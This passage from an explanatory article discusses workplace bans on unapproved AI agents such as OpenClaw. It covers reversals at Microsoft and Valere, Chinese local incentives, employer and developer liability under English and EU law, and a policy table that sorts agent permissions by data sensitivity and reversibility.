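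An employer's ban could work better or worse than these national restrictions. An Italian programmer risked little by using a VPN, while the Meta executive's staff could lose their jobs for breaking the ban. An employer can also cancel tokens and inspect laptops. But an employee can evade the ban by using her own phone.

Workers also hide their AI use for reasons other than bans. Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* (2025) reports that one in three office workers who use generative AI at work keep it secret. Some do so because their employer bans a favourite tool, but others want an advantage over colleagues or fear looking replaceable. Written guidelines don't guarantee openness either. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) describes a company that had AI guidelines and a handbook but did not know that its staff were using ChatGPT.

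### What a ban can still achieve

A ban may reduce the total risk even if some employees keep using agents in secret. Suppose 100 employees run agents openly, and after a ban 70 of them stop and 30 continue in secret. The ban increases the total risk only if a hidden agent is more than about 3.3 times as dangerous as an open one (100 ÷ 30). These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A hidden agent could plausibly be that much more dangerous if it runs on an unpatched server, but if the company never supervised the open agents, hiding them may add no danger.

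A ban is likely to stop mainly casual users. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy which suggests that restrictions seldom eliminate a practice but can make it difficult enough to discourage casual users. The analyst would be harder to deter because her agent saves her ten hours a week. A ban might therefore remove many agents that did little and leave those with the most access.

A ban also makes responsibility inside the company clearer. If the rule is in writing and the analyst has read it, she can't claim she thought her agent was allowed. The security team can cancel an unknown token without having to argue about whether anyone approved it. A company that offers approved agents can still forbid all others, so the two policies conflict only when a company bans agents and offers no alternative.

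### Organisations that changed their minds

Microsoft's reversal attracted the most attention. At a conference on 4 March 2026, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he couldn't launch OpenClaw because people would consider it "Microsoft launching a virus". In the same answer he called it "a fantastic innovation", according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft CEO Nadella*. 404 Media reports that Microsoft began piloting an OpenClaw-based assistant, ClawPilot, internally that month. By 1 May ClawPilot had more than 3,000 daily users, up from 100 a week earlier, according to GeekWire. Three months after Nadella's remark, Microsoft announced Scout, a product built on OpenClaw.

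Scout differs from the program that the analyst installed. Microsoft says it gives the agent its own identity, checks and signs every software package, and keeps tokens and policy controls outside the agent's container, which it treats as untrusted. Users must approve every action that changes something, according to Runtime's *How Microsoft took on the OpenClaw fad*. Microsoft first offered Scout as an experimental release to customers in its early-access programme. Launching this version is consistent with Nadella's objection to launching ordinary OpenClaw, so the reversal is smaller than it looks.

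It is also weak evidence that Scout is safe. An internal strategy document that 404 Media obtained describes a plan to "make people addicted" to the assistant before adding more functions. In Barry's *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus'*, Zbyněk Sopuch of the data security firm Safetica attributes the change to competitive pressure. Microsoft evidently decided that the product was worth the risk, but it had a commercial reason to do so.

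Valere, a software company, changed its position in a week. Its president banned OpenClaw on the day an employee mentioned it in a company chat. The chief executive then let a research team try it on an old computer, and gave a team 60 days to find out whether they could make it safe enough. The ban gave the company time to test the agent before deciding whether to allow it. Employers also relaxed their restrictions on chatbots, though over a longer period. Humlum and Vestergaard note that many employers restricted ChatGPT at first, but by late 2024 outright bans were rare and remained mainly in occupations such as financial advice and law.

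China seemed to promote and restrict OpenClaw at the same time. According to Fortune (2026), Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) to single-owner companies, and Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for OpenClaw-powered breakthroughs in robotics and industry. Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, dates Longgang's plan to 7 March, four days before Bloomberg reported the notices to state bodies. Cheng adds that the incentives came from districts, while Beijing and Shanghai offered none.

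The difference mostly reflects who the users were rather than a change of mind. The districts wanted start-ups to build products, while the notices protected banks and government offices that hold sensitive data. An AI "digital employee" in Shenzhen, informally called "Government Lobster" (OpenClaw's mascot is a lobster), comes closest to a contradiction. Shenzhen Government Online reports that it works within the government's external network and uses its existing cloud security. But it is an approved system, which some of the notices would have allowed.

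### Who answers for what the agent does?

Suppose the analyst's agent emails one supplier's bank details to another supplier, and a criminal uses them. The analyst, her employer, OpenClaw's developers and the model provider could each blame someone else. The agent can't be liable, because the law doesn't treat it as a person.

**The employer** is the most likely to pay. Many legal systems hold an employer liable to outsiders for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. English law calls this vicarious liability. A ban doesn't necessarily prevent it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver blocked a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden it, and the court held the employer liable because he was still doing his job. The analyst was also doing her job when she used an agent to process invoices.

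The colleague who steals supplier prices is a different case. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal grudge rather than his employer's business.

Companies have also failed to shift the blame to software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. But Air Canada had chosen to put that chatbot on its website, and none of these three decisions concerned an agent that an employee had built without approval. They are therefore only a guide to how a court might treat the analyst's agent.

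Some debts don't depend on liability for wrongdoing. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the company still owes Harbour Packaging €3,180 under their contract.

**Data protection law** also places duties on the employer. Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must protect it with appropriate measures. It needs a suitable contract with any provider that processes the data on its behalf, and the analyst's personal account doesn't provide one. The company must also report many kinds of breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. If it doesn't know about the agent, it may discover a breach very late. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned of breaches reported to it in which employees had entered personal data into chatbots, often against their employer's rules. A written ban helps show that a company took the problem seriously,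 but a regulator may also ask how the company enforced it.

The EU AI Act places duties on "deployers", meaning people or organisations that use an AI system under their authority for non-personal purposes. The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, for which deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Processing supplier invoices is not normally a high-risk use, but a personnel manager who builds an agent to rank applicants could make her employer subject to these duties. It is unclear whether an employer counts as the deployer of an agent it does not know about.

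The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. A company should check the amended text before relying on either date.

**The analyst** may face discipline or dismissal, especially if she ignored a clear ban. An outsider could in principle sue her too, but would more likely sue her employer, which has more money and probably insurance. If the employer pays damages, the amount it can recover from her varies between countries, some of which protect employees who were only careless.

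OpenClaw's developers release the program under the MIT licence, which provides it "as is", without warranty, and excludes their liability for damage. That makes a claim by the analyst or her employer difficult, although some countries don't let a disclaimer cover deliberate or grossly negligent harm. The supplier never accepted the licence, but would still have to show that the developers owed it a duty. A new EU directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity and compensates individuals, not companies.

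The model provider has a contract with the analyst, and such contracts usually limit what the provider must pay. The employer isn't a party to the contract and would have to show that the provider, not the analyst who chose the permissions, was legally responsible for the loss.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies before they use agents. An organisation can name an owner for an approved agent and negotiate terms with its provider, but it can't do either for an agent it doesn't know about.

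### A policy by data and reversibility

The same guidance tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A company could turn this into a policy that staff can apply themselves, using data sensitivity as a rough measure of impact. The policy would forbid unregistered agents on any company account and set rules for the rest.

| Most sensitive data the agent can reach | It only reads or drafts | It makes changes the company can undo | It takes actions the company can't undo |
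|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | Allow once the employee registers it | Allow with its own account | A person approves each action |
| Ordinary internal documents | Allow on an approved service | Allow on an approved service, with backups it can't reach | A person approves each action, and the security team reviews the agent first |
| Personal data, payments or secrets | Review each case, and allow no route to outsiders | Review each case, and have a person check changes against the original documents | Do not allow |

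The Five Eyes agencies' advice would rule out agents for all the work in the bottom row for now. A company that follows it should expect some staff to be tempted to build their own agents for that work, and should watch its finance and personnel systems most closely.

An agent's column depends on what it can do, regardless of what its owner intends. Nobody can undo a leak, so an agent that can read payment data and send mail to outsiders belongs in the last column, even if its owner only wants drafts. The analyst's agent belongs there, and the company should switch it off. The smaller version, which reads one folder and writes only to a queue of draft payments, belongs in the first column of the same row. The company could approve that version after a review, as long as the company also has a contract with the model provider or runs the model itself.
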